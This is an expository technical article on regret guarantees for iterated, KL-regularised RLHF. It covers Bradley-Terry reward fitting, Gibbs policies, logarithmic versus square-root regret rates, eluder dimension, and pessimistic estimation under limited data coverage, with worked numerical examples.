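# Regret guarantees for repeated KL-regularised policy improvement on accumulating preference data

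## The setting and the definition of regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and training then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Developers often repeat this cycle, because the updated model gives answers that the old comparisons did not include. In this repeated form, called iterated or online RLHF, each cycle adds new comparisons to the old ones and refits the reward model on all of them. A penalty based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the language model close to the version from which preference training began.

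Each cycle uses a partly wrong reward estimate, so the model it produces falls short of the best one attainable. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls over all cycles. Researchers have proved upper bounds on regret, but they disagree about how to handle uncertainty. The procedure can add a bonus to the estimated scores of answers whose scores are uncertain, subtract a penalty from them, or use the scores unchanged. Comparing these options requires exact definitions of a cycle and a shortfall.

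### One round

The theory treats a language model as a policy π, a rule that assigns to each prompt x a probability π(a|x) for every possible response a. The whole response counts as one action, and the response to one prompt has no influence on which prompt comes next. Problems of this shape go by the name of contextual bandits. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, write the procedure out in a very bare form, with a single human label per round. In round t the learner, meaning the whole training procedure, goes through these steps:

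1. It draws a prompt from a fixed distribution of prompts.
2. It samples one response from the current policy π_t and another from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training.
3. A person compares the two responses and returns a label for the preferred one.
4. The learner adds the prompt, the two responses and the label to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. It refits the reward function on the whole dataset by maximum likelihood.
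6. It computes π_{t+1}, the policy that would be best if the fitted reward were the true one.

Papers differ in the second step. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, samples both responses from π_t. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, allow a separate second policy, the "enhancer", meant to produce responses that the existing data cover poorly. They also collect a batch of m comparisons per round instead of one, which is closer to practice. They cite two developers who ran the cycle about once a week.

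The sixth step always starts from the same π_ref, so each new policy depends on earlier policies only through the data they helped to collect. A bad policy in round 10, for example, affects round 11 only by adding one comparison to the data. If the learner instead used each round's policy as the reference for the next, the successive shifts would accumulate and, as Xiong and colleagues point out, the reward estimates would come to dominate the final policy.

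### From labels to a best policy

To learn a reward from comparisons, the theory needs an assumption about how people compare. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a true reward R⋆(x, a), and a person prefers response a¹ to response a² with probability

P(a¹ beats a²) = σ(R⋆(x, a¹) − R⋆(x, a²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under Bradley-Terry, a person is equally likely to pick either of two responses with equal rewards, and a reward gap of 0.5 gives a 62% chance that they pick the better one. Most of the papers discussed here confine rewards to the interval from 0 to 1, so no response can beat another more than σ(1), or 73%, of the time.

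Maximum likelihood then picks, from a given class of reward functions, the R̂ that makes the observed labels most probable, which is the one that maximises the sum of log σ(R̂(x, winner) − R̂(x, loser)) over the dataset. The proofs assume realisability, meaning that the true reward belongs to the class. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so a constant added to the rewards of all responses to one prompt cannot be determined from the data. This ambiguity is harmless because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced the training method DPO, such a constant does not change the best policy.

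"Best" refers to the KL-regularised value of a policy:

J(π) = E[R⋆(x, a)] − (1/η)·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The first expectation is over prompts and over responses sampled from π. In the second, KL(p‖q) is the sum over responses of p(a)·log(p(a)/q(a)). The number η is the KL strength, and a larger η means a weaker penalty for departing from the reference policy.

The policy with the highest value has a closed form, which takes three lines to derive. Fix a prompt, take any reward function R, and bring both parts of the value under one expectation:

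E_π[R(a)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref) = (1/η)·E_π[log(π_ref(a)·e^(ηR(a)) / π(a))].

The numerator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to one. Let Z be its actual sum and write π_R(a) = π_ref(a)·e^(ηR(a))/Z. The numerator equals Z·π_R(a), so the right-hand side becomes

(1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_R).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The unique maximiser is therefore π_R, the Gibbs policy for R, and its value at this prompt is (1/η)·log Z. Step 6 of the round computes the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward, and the optimal policy π⋆ is the Gibbs policy for the true reward.

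A Gibbs policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^η. A response that the reference model never gives keeps probability zero whatever its reward. For a language model, nobody can compute Z exactly, because it sums over every possible text. Developers approximate the step with reinforcement learning or DPO, and the theory assumes that the step succeeds.

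Papers in this literature use conflicting notation for the penalty. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use η as above, as do Wu and colleagues and Kang. Rafailov and colleagues put a coefficient β in front of the KL term, so η = 1/β. Xiong and colleagues put η in front of the KL term, so their η is the reciprocal of the one used here, and the value of 0.1 that they fix in their experiments becomes η = 10. Their β sets the width of a confidence region.

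### Regret as a running total of divergences

Over T rounds, the regret is

Regret(T) = [J(π⋆) − J(π_1)] + … + [J(π⋆) − J(π_T)].

This definition of regret counts the loss from π_t, the policy that generates the first response, but not the loss from the second response. Other definitions exist, and the choice affects how good the guarantees look.

The derivation of the Gibbs policy has already done the work needed to rewrite this sum. Take R to be the true reward and average over prompts. The value of any policy π is then the average of (1/η)·log Z minus (1/η)·E[KL(π‖π⋆)], and for π⋆ itself the second part vanishes. Subtracting one from the other gives

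J(π⋆) − J(π) = (1/η)·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π⋆(·|x))],

an identity that Kang proves in the same way. Regret is the accumulated divergence of the learner's policies from the optimal policy, divided by η. No round can contribute a negative amount, so a lucky round never pays for a bad one. And the shortfall reaches zero only when the learner matches the optimal policy's probabilities on essentially every prompt; ranking the responses correctly is not enough.

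A case with two responses shows what that implies. Suppose the reference policy gives each response probability one half, the better response has a true reward 0.5 above the other, and η = 1. The optimal policy picks the better response with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622. A learner with no data estimates the gap at 0 and so picks it with probability 0.5. The divergence between the two policies is

0.5·log(0.5/0.622) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.378) ≈ 0.031,

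and with η = 1 that is also the round's regret. The direct calculation agrees: the optimal policy has value log((e^0.5 + 1)/2) ≈ 0.281 if the worse response has reward 0, the even policy has value 0.25, and the difference is 0.031. The first round of a run looks like this, since Kang and Wu and colleagues both start from the reference policy.

Other estimates of the gap give other shortfalls:

| Estimated gap | Probability of the better response | Regret of the round |
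|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.622 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.026 |
| none: always picks the better response | 1 | 0.474 |

Halving the error in the estimated gap, from 0.5 to 0.25, cuts the regret to about a quarter. Overestimating the gap gives nearly as much regret as estimating it to be zero, even though the resulting policy gives the better response more often than the optimal policy does. The policy in the last row always gives the better response, but its regret is fifteen times that of the policy with an estimated gap of zero, because at η = 1 the KL penalty for moving so far from the reference policy exceeds the reward gained.

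These figures change considerably with η. At η = 10, the value Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, the optimal policy picks the better response with probability σ(5) = 0.993, although people still prefer it in only 62% of comparisons. Estimating the gap as 0 now gives a regret of 0.181 per round.

### What a sub-linear bound promises

A learner that never updated its policy in the two-response case at η = 1 would incur regret of 0.031 every round, so its total regret would grow linearly, reaching 31 after a thousand rounds and 310 after ten thousand. Regret is sub-linear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, in which case Regret(T)/T, the average shortfall per round, goes to zero.

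If we save all T policies and deploy one chosen uniformly at random, its expected shortfall is exactly the average, Regret(T)/T. Since individual shortfalls are never negative, at most a tenth of the rounds can have a shortfall above ten times this average. Redrawing the policy for each prompt does at least as well, because the KL penalty of a mixture of policies is at most the average of their penalties.

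A bound on regret therefore tells us how many rounds guarantee an average shortfall of at most ε. If regret is at most C·√T, the average shortfall is at most C/√T, which falls to ε after C²/ε² rounds. If regret is at most C·log T, the average shortfall is at most C·(log T)/T, which falls to ε after roughly (C/ε)·log(C/ε) rounds. With C = 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds under the first bound and about 650 under the second. A shortfall of 0.001 takes a million and about 9,100. The constants in the actual theorems are far from 1 and differ between the two kinds of bound, so a logarithmic bound with a large enough constant can be weaker at any realistic number of rounds.

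Xiong and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for rewards that are linear in a set of features. Wu and colleagues prove one of order log T. In problems without a KL penalty, where the best policy always gives the single best response, an older proof shows that no learner can beat √T in general. The limit is lower with the penalty. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that for small ε a learner needs at least on the order of η/ε samples, multiplied by a term for the size of the reward class, and that a two-stage sampling scheme attains this order when the reference policy covers the responses well. Logarithmic regret converts to nearly the same sample count, with one extra logarithm.

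These conversions count each human label as one round, but a batched round contains many labels. The batch guarantee of Xiong and colleagues needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², as the √T rate would suggest, but the number of rounds depends only on the number of features, not on ε. This matters for applying the random-draw argument to large models, where it is feasible to keep a dozen checkpoints but not one per label.

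The most obvious limit of a regret bound is that it does not guarantee a good final policy, which is the one a developer would naturally release. Suppose the shortfall is 0.031 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero in all others. The regret grows only logarithmically and is 0.34 after 1,024 rounds, yet the policy in round 1,024 is as bad as the one in round 1. Similarly, the batch theorem of Xiong and colleagues guarantees that some round among the T yields a good policy but does not identify which, so their algorithm returns the policy that scores best on a validation set. Some proofs do cover the final policy. Wang and colleagues study the simpler setting where the learner observes rewards directly, and they prove their regret bound by showing that the shortfall in round t is at most 1/t, up to constants and logarithms. Even then, the policy can get worse from one round to the next while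 the bound keeps falling, because one unrepresentative label can move the estimate away from the truth.

Low regret also does not show that the true reward R⋆ measures how good an answer is. R⋆ is whichever function reproduces the labellers' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. If labellers favour confident answers over correct ones, R⋆ assigns confident answers higher reward, and a learner with vanishing regret converges on a policy that favours them too, as far as η allows it to move from the reference model.

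## How a growing dataset turns into a regret bound

Regret is sub-linear only if the reward estimate keeps improving as comparisons accumulate. The proofs that it does improve all use the same argument. They bound each round's regret by the error in the reward estimate, show that this error is small on the comparisons already in the dataset, and then extend this result to the responses that the current policy generates. Some details of the last step differ between optimistic and greedy learners.

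### A round's regret is a squared error

Let Δ = R̂_t − R⋆ be the error in the reward function used to compute the learner's policy π_t in round t. To find how much regret this error causes, we add it gradually. Let R_s = R⋆ + s·Δ for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, and let p_s be the Gibbs policy for R_s. Then p_0 is the optimal policy π⋆, and p_1 is π_t.

Each p_s is proportional to π⋆·e^(ηsΔ), so at a given prompt its divergence from π⋆ is

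KL(p_s ‖ π⋆) = s·A′(s) − A(s), where A(s) = log E_π⋆[e^(ηsΔ)].

The derivative of this expression is s·A″(s), and A″(s) equals η² times the variance of Δ under p_s. A policy's shortfall is its divergence from π⋆ divided by η, so as s increases the shortfall grows at the rate η·s·Var(Δ). By the mean value theorem, the total growth from s = 0 to s = 1 equals this rate at some point γ in between. A variance never exceeds the corresponding mean square, which gives

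J(π⋆) − J(π_t) = η·γ·E[Var_{p_γ}(Δ)] ≤ η·E_{a∼p_γ}[Δ(x, a)²].

Wang and colleagues prove the same bound. The policy p_γ is the Gibbs policy for a reward function partway between the true reward and the estimated one.

The regret is quadratic in the error because its growth rate contains the factor s. At s = 0 the policy is already optimal and the value is flat, so the first small error adds almost no regret. Each further increase in error adds regret in proportion to the error already present. In the two-response example with η = 1, a true gap of 0.5 and an estimated gap of 0, the variance of Δ stays between 0.059 and 0.063 along the whole path. Half of that is about 0.031, the regret computed earlier.

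Human labels carry information only about differences between rewards, so the bound needs a version for pairs. Define the gap error of a pair as the estimated reward gap between its two responses minus the true gap:

e_t(x, a¹, a²) = [R̂_t(x, a¹) − R̂_t(x, a²)] − [R⋆(x, a¹) − R⋆(x, a²)].

Adding a constant to Δ at one prompt does not change its variance. Wang and colleagues use this freedom to subtract the average error under the reference policy, and they obtain

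J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ η·E[e_t(x, a¹, a²)²],

with a¹ sampled from p_γ and a² from π_ref. In the two-response example the right-hand side is 0.125, four times the true regret.

### Why ignoring the KL term gives the first power

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, trace the √T rates of earlier work, including that of Xiong and colleagues, to a single omission. Let Ĵ be the KL-regularised value computed with R̂_t in place of R⋆. The earlier analyses split the shortfall as follows:

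J(π⋆) − J(π_t) = E_π⋆[R⋆ − R̂_t] + E_{π_t}[R̂_t − R⋆] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π_t)].

Since π_t maximises Ĵ, the last bracket is never positive, so dropping it leaves a valid upper bound. The remaining terms are linear in the reward error under two policies. Xiong and colleagues keep the bracket in their theorems as a term subtracted from the bound, but do not use it to improve the rate.

Keeping it restores the square in a few lines. By the identity from the previous section, the bracket equals −K/η, where K = KL(π⋆‖π_t). The two error terms together equal the sum over responses of (π_t − π⋆)·Δ. If b is the largest error in absolute value at this prompt, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions by their KL divergence, limits that sum to b·√(2K). The shortfall is therefore at most

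b·√(2K) − K/η ≤ η·b²/2,

because the left-hand side is largest when √(2K) = η·b. In words, the reward error can do damage only by moving π_t away from π⋆, and the KL term charges for that movement.

In the two-response example, we can shift the errors to −0.25 and +0.25, because adding the same constant to both doesn't change the policy. The bound with the KL term is 0.031, which matches the true regret to three decimals. Without the KL term, bounding the error under each policy by its absolute value gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

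Without a KL penalty, a learner's actual loss, not just the bound on it, can be proportional to the estimation error. Suppose one response is better than another by 0.01 but is estimated to be worse by 0.01, so the error in the gap is 0.02. An unpenalised learner always picks the worse response and loses 0.01, half the gap error. With η = 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the KL-regularised learner's probabilities stay close to one half, and the same error causes a loss of about 0.00005.

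### Error on the comparisons already collected

The next part of the argument shows that a maximum-likelihood estimate cannot be badly wrong on its own data. Suppose that for some pair of responses a person prefers the first with true probability p, while a candidate reward function implies probability q. After one label, the candidate's likelihood divided by the true function's likelihood is either q/p or (1−q)/(1−p). The expected square root of this ratio is

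√(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)) ≤ 1 − (p−q)²/2 ≤ e^(−(p−q)²/2).

Over many comparisons these factors multiply. If the squared differences (p−q)² add up to S, the expected square root of the overall ratio is at most e^(−S/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the candidate fits the labels at least as well as the truth does is then at most e^(−S/2).

With N candidates in the class and T rounds there are N·T occasions for such a coincidence. Setting N·T·e^(−S/2) equal to a failure probability δ gives S = 2·log(NT/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t,

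the sum of (p̂_i − p_i)² over all earlier comparisons i is at most 2·log(NT/δ),

where p̂_i is the preference probability that the fitted reward implies. Wang and colleagues take a bound of this form from Wu and colleagues. It does not matter which policy produced the responses. The pair in round i depends on earlier labels, but given the pair, the new label is a fresh draw from the true probabilities, and the calculation goes through one round at a time.

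Wang and colleagues use the slope of σ to turn errors in probability into errors in reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between two rewards lies between −1 and 1. On that interval, the error in the gap is at most 2e ≈ 5.4 times the error in probability. The summed squared gap error on past data is therefore at most C·log(NT/δ), with C = 8e² ≈ 59.

The argument uses realisability, the assumption that the true function is in the class, only once. The calculation rules out badly wrong candidates that fit the data as well as the true function. The maximum-likelihood estimate fits at least as well as every function in the class, so if the true function is in the class, the estimate is not badly wrong. If the true function is outside the class, the estimate only has to fit as well as the best approximation in the class. That approximation may be off by a fixed amount on every comparison,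 in which case the summed error grows in proportion to the amount of data.

The bound limits the sum of the squared errors, and this limit hardly grows as comparisons arrive, so the average squared error after t comparisons is at most of order 1/t. The constants are large, though. With a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, log(NT/δ) is 23.7 and the average squared gap error is at most 1.4. This allows a typical error of 1.2, even though no true gap exceeds 1, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. With a million comparisons, the typical gap error is at most 0.04.

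For infinite classes, such as neural networks with continuous weights, the proofs replace N with a covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy.

### From old comparisons to new responses

A small error on old comparisons does not by itself imply a small error on new ones. If every past comparison involves short answers, two reward functions can score all of those answers the same and still score long answers differently. As the policy changes, it may start to produce long answers.

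The uncertainty of a new pair measures how far such disagreement can go. For any two functions in the class, take the difference between the reward gaps they assign to a pair. Then

U_t² = the largest value, over all R₁ and R₂ in the class, of (difference on the new pair)² / (λ + sum of squared differences on the past pairs),

where λ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Since R̂_t and R⋆ are both in the class, the squared gap error on the new pair is at most U_t²·(λ + C·log(NT/δ)).

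The eluder dimension d is the largest possible sum of min(1, U_t²) over T rounds, across all sequences of prompts and responses. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the number of times new data can be surprising. They note that the original definition counted only the number of surprises, while this one also accounts for their size.

The linear case shows why the total can stay small. Let each response have k numerical features, collected in a vector φ(x, a), and let the reward be a weighted sum θ·φ(x, a). The reward gap of a pair then depends only on z = φ(x, a¹) − φ(x, a²). With Σ_t = λI + the sum of z_i·z_iᵀ over past pairs, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives, for suitably scaled λ,

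U_t² ≤ z_tᵀ·Σ_t⁻¹·z_t.

Suppose first that each comparison isolates a single feature, so that z has a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. With λ = 1, the first comparison of a feature has U² = 1, the second has 1/2, and the third has 1/3. If 1,000 rounds are divided evenly among ten features, each feature contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2, and the total is about 52.

For general directions the proof tracks the determinant of Σ_t, which measures the volume of feature space that the data have explored. A new pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + z_tᵀ·Σ_t⁻¹·z_t, so every uncertain pair enlarges it considerably. But with feature differences of length at most one, the determinant can never exceed (λ + T/k)^k. Taking logarithms, and using min(1, u) ≤ 2·log(1 + u), gives

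d ≤ 2k·log(1 + T/(kλ)).

With ten features, 1,000 rounds and λ = 1, this is 92. The dimension is proportional to the number of features and grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Other classes can have a much larger eluder dimension. Suppose there are a million reward functions, each of which gives reward 1 to one particular response and 0 to all others. The learner finds out nothing about the other responses by comparing two of them, so nearly every new response has full uncertainty. The eluder dimension is then close to a million on a long enough run, although log N is only 14. No small bound is known for the eluder dimension of a large language model used as a reward model, and the linear bound applies only if the model's features stay fixed while the learner fits the final weights.

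### The slow rate and the fast rate

Adding up the squared errors over T rounds gives

Regret(T) ≲ η·C·log(NT/δ)·d.

This is the fast rate, of order d·log T. However, the shortfall involves responses from the intermediate policy p_γ, while the eluder dimension controls the error on responses the learner collected. Zhao and colleagues remove this mismatch with an exploration bonus, and Wang and colleagues can instead use the fact that the two policies' probabilities differ by a bounded factor. Passing from expected to realised uncertainty introduces a further factor of about 1.6 and a term in log(1/δ).

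Zhao and colleagues prove regret of order η·d·log(NT/δ) when the learner observes rewards directly. To their knowledge, this was the first logarithmic bound for this problem without a coverage assumption. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order when the learner observes comparisons instead, in a variant where it picks the second response for its uncertainty.

An analysis with first-power errors has to add up U_t instead of U_t². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, so

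Regret(T) ≲ √(C·log(NT/δ)·d·T).

This is the slow rate, of order √(dT). The data and the estimator can be the same in both cases, but the error in the reward enters the regret at a different power in each.

A simplified calculation shows how much the power matters. Suppose the squared error in round t is 1/t, so the error is 1/√t, ignoring constants.

| Rounds T | Sum of 1/t | Sum of 1/√t |
|---|---|---|
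| 100 | 5.2 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 198.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1,998.5 |

After 1,000 rounds, the average per round is 0.0075 with squared errors and 0.062 with first-power errors. From 1,000 rounds to a million, the sum roughly doubles with squared errors and grows 32-fold with first-power errors.

Describing the fast rate as order d·log T leaves out some further logarithms. For linear rewards, d contains a factor of log T, and the logarithm of the covering number that replaces N is proportional to k. Written out in full, the fast rate is then of order η·k²·(log T)², still far below √T for large T.

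### If the learner discards old comparisons

The theorems above assume that the learner refits on everything it has collected. Suppose instead that it collects m comparisons in each round and fits the reward on those alone. The likelihood bound holds for any number of labels, so it applies to the m labels of one batch, and the average squared gap error on that batch is at most C·log(NT/δ)/m. This limit is the same in every round, so adding it up over the rounds gives a bound proportional to T/m.

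In the two-response example, regret itself grows linearly, not just its upper bound. Let η = 1, let the true gap be 0.5, and let every comparison show both responses. A gap estimated from m labels has a variance of about 1/(m·p(1−p)), where p = 0.622 is the probability that a person picks the better response. At η = 1, the optimal policy picks that response with the same probability, so a small gap error adds regret of about half its square times p(1−p). The two factors of p(1−p) cancel, leaving an expected regret of about 1/(2m) per round.

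Suppose two learners each collect 100 labels per round. The first uses only the latest batch, so its expected regret is about 0.005 in every round after the first, which adds up to about 5 after 1,000 rounds and 50 after 10,000. The second keeps all its data. In round t it fits 100(t − 1) labels, and its expected regret is about 0.005/(t − 1). Including 0.031 for the first round, its total is about 0.07 after 1,000 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000.

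A learner that discards old data still does better than one that never learns, but it can lower its average regret only by enlarging the batch. This analysis assumes that R⋆ stays the same from round to round. If the labellers' standards change, old comparisons reflect a reward function that no longer applies, and keeping them can bias the estimate.

### Updating once per batch

A learner can also keep all its data but update the policy only once every m comparisons. This doesn't change the bound on past error, which depends on the number of labels, not the number of updates. It does make exploration worse, because all m pairs in a batch come from the same policies, so the learner can't use what it learns from the first pair to choose the others.

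In the single-feature example, suppose 100,000 comparisons are divided evenly among ten features. If the learner updates after each comparison, the uncertainties min(1, U²) add up to about 98. If it updates after batches of 100 that each concern one feature, the total rises to about 1,050. Nearly all of the increase comes from each feature's first batch, in which every pair counts as fully uncertain. Ten times as many comparisons would add only about 23 in either case. Batching therefore adds a one-time term of order k·m to the total but doesn't change its logarithmic growth.

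Xiong and colleagues go to the other extreme, with few updates and very large batches. Their proof bounds the number of rounds in which the uncertainty U is large. In the linear case with λ = 1, U can exceed one half in at most about 23 rounds per feature, however long the run. A run with more rounds than that must include one where U is at most one half, and the remaining error in that round is the statistical error of a large sample. Their guarantee therefore holds for some round, not necessarily the last.

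Up to constants, the proof requires T ≈ k·log T rounds of m = k/(γ²ε²) comparisons each, where γ here is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward gaps. For ten features, gaps of at most 1 and a target shortfall of ε = 0.1, this gives 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons. The batch size contains 1/ε² because the proof uses first-power errors. With squared errors, the same calculation would give batches of order η·k/(γ²ε), or about 2,600 comparisons at η = 1, ignoring any increase from passing to the intermediate policy.

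## Pessimistic estimates and the coverage of a fixed dataset

The bounds in the previous section rely on fresh labels. If the learner overestimates a response's reward, its next policy gives that response more often, people compare it with others, and the estimate comes down. But developers often train on a fixed set of old comparisons, and every iterated pipeline has a last batch. Without new labels, overestimates go uncorrected. Advocates of pessimism conclude that the learner should lower each response's estimated reward according to how uncertain it is before computing a policy.

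The argument holds even if the errors average zero, because the policy favours the responses with the highest fitted rewards, and overestimated responses are more likely to be among them. If 100 responses are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, the highest estimate is on average about 0.5 too high. Xiong and colleagues express this technically, noting that the error under the learner's own policy is hard to bound because the error and the policy come from the same data. They connect this to reward over-optimisation, in which a model's learned reward keeps rising after it has stopped tracking the true reward.

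### What one overestimate costs

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and η = 10:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| Poor | 0.499 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0 | 0.00001 |

If the reference policy generates both responses in each of 1,000 comparisons, the rare response appears about twice. When it appears twice, it wins both comparisons about one time in five. If it wins both and the other data fix the gap between the good and poor responses at 0.5, maximum likelihood assigns the rare response a reward of 1, the highest value allowed. The Gibbs policy for these estimates produces the rare response 23% of the time, and its shortfall is 0.20. Underestimating the rare response's reward by the same amount would lead to a shortfall of about a millionth, because the optimal policy almost never produces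 that response.

Pessimism does cause a shortfall when the rare response is excellent. If its true reward is 1 and the learner treats it as 0, the shortfall is 0.026. In this example, trusting a bad rare response causes a shortfall about eight times as large as missing a good one does.

### Coverage of every policy and of the optimal policy

Suppose the responses in the dataset come from π_ref. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

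C_π = the largest value, over prompts and responses, of π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x).

A small coefficient C_π means that the dataset contains many of the responses that π gives. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, distinguish coverage of every policy, which bounds C_π for all policies that the learner might produce, from coverage of the optimal policy, which bounds only C_π⋆.

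In the example, C_π⋆ is 0.993/0.5, or about 2. But the Gibbs policy for a reward function that assigns a reward of 1 to the rare response and 0 to the others chooses the rare response with probability 0.957, so its coefficient is 957. The dataset therefore covers the optimal policy well but some other policies very badly.

Probability ratios ignore what one response can reveal about another. For a class of reward functions, Zhao, Ji and colleagues also use

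D²(x, a) = the largest value, over all R₁ and R₂ in the class, of (R₁(x, a) − R₂(x, a))² / E_π_ref[(R₁ − R₂)²].

D² resembles the uncertainty U² of the previous section, with an average over π_ref in place of a sum over past pairs. Coverage of every policy requires D² to be small for every prompt and response, while coverage of the optimal policy requires D² to be small only on average over the responses that π⋆ gives. When the labels are comparisons, the definition also allows a constant shift in reward at each prompt.

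The two measures can differ widely. In one construction, the reward is linear in the features, and three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third response can be as rare as we like, which makes C_π⋆ very large. But its reward is the sum of the other two rewards, so the data determine it well and the average of D² under π⋆ is at most 12.

### Why a penalty removes the stronger requirement

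The previous section showed that an estimated reward with error Δ = R̂ − R⋆ leads to a shortfall of at most η·E[Δ²], where the expectation is over p_γ, a policy partway between the optimal policy π⋆ and the learner's. The data may not cover p_γ even if they cover π⋆. In the example, π⋆ almost never gives the overestimated rare response, while the learner's policy gives it 23% of the time. The mean squared error rises from 0.00001 under π⋆ to 0.23 under the learner's policy. Since the learner does not know which responses it has overestimated, a bound for the plain estimate has to allow for p_γ being any Gibbs policy.

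Now suppose that R̂ never exceeds R⋆, so that Δ ≤ 0 everywhere. The policies on the path are p_s, proportional to π⋆·e^(ηsΔ), and differentiating the mean squared error along the path gives

d/ds E_{p_s}[Δ²] = η·Cov_{p_s}(Δ², Δ).

When Δ is never positive, Δ² falls as Δ rises, so this covariance cannot be positive. In other words, moving along the path takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The mean squared error is therefore highest at the start, where the policy is π⋆, and

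J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ η·E_π⋆[Δ²],

where π̂ is the learner's policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues introduced this step, and it is what lets them drop coverage of every policy.

The learner makes R̂ an underestimate by subtracting from the plain estimate a penalty Γ(x, a) at least as large as that estimate's error. The error of R̂ then lies between −2Γ and 0, so the shortfall is at most 4η·E_π⋆[Γ²]. When the labels are comparisons, the penalty only has to be at least as large as the error that remains after shifting the plain estimate by the best constant for each prompt, because such a shift doesn't change the Gibbs policy.

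The penalty needs to be small only for responses that π⋆ is likely to give, so it can be very large for responses that π⋆ rarely gives without affecting the bound much.

### From order 1/ε² to order 1/ε

Xiong and colleagues gave an offline algorithm for rewards that are linear in k features, in two versions. The first penalises the policy as a whole. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood and then maximises the fitted KL-regularised value minus

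β·‖E_π[φ(x, a)] − ν‖.

With φ and Σ as in the previous section, the norm of a vector v is √(vᵀ·Σ⁻¹·v), which is large in directions that the data explore poorly. The vector ν is a baseline, typically the average features of the reference policy's responses. With high probability, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β·‖E_π[φ(x, a)] − ν‖

for every policy π in the class. Taking π = π_ref with this baseline makes the right-hand side zero, so the new policy is at least as good as the reference policy however poor the data are. Taking π = π⋆ gives the bound on the shortfall.

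The second version subtracts β·‖φ(x, a) − ν‖ from the fitted reward of each response and computes the Gibbs policy for this penalised reward. Its bound is looser, because an average of norms is at least as large as the norm of the average. But it is easier to use, since ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise the penalised reward and DPO can include the penalty as a margin in its loss.

Neither version has an exact penalty for neural networks. Xiong and colleagues point to a heuristic by Coste and colleagues, who train five reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of the models' scores from their mean. This reduced over-optimisation in their experiments, but the five models can agree on a wrong score.

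If the data cover π⋆ well, the norm in the bound shrinks like 1/√n for n comparisons, so reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. This proof, like their online one, bounds the shortfall by the first power of the error. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* had already shown that on the order of 1/ε comparisons are enough, but only when the data cover every policy.

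Zhao, Ji and colleagues get both advantages. They prove that for small ε, up to logarithms and the size of the reward class, a number of comparisons of order

η·min(D²_π⋆, C_π⋆)/ε

is enough, where D²_π⋆ is the average of D² under the optimal policy. They also show that on some problems every method needs at least order η·C_π⋆/ε, again multiplied by a term for the size of the class. Poor coverage of the optimal policy is therefore a real obstacle, which no clever estimator can remove in general.

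The simulations agree with the theory. In problems with two responses, the shortfall of the pessimistic policy falls roughly as 1/n. In a test that treats handwritten digits as prompts and the ten digit labels as responses, poor coverage raises the shortfall when the sample is small, and the gap closes as the data grow. None of these experiments involves a language model.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle the simplest case almost completely. The learner observes noisy rewards directly, and there are S prompts and A responses with no shared features. The penalty for a response that appears N times in the data is √(4·log(2SA/δ)/N). Up to logarithms, the shortfall of this method is of order

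- √(S·A·C_π⋆/n) when n is below about η²·S·A·C_π⋆,
- η·S·A·C_π⋆/n when n is above it.

Lower bounds of the same order hold in both ranges. With the values from the three-response example, and ignoring constants, the fast rate starts at about 600 samples, where the shortfall is about 0.1. The factor A is unavoidable partly because a KL-regularised learner must match the optimal probabilities of many responses, so it needs accurate reward estimates for all of them. For a language model, A would be the number of possible texts, so the bound is useless unless responses share features.

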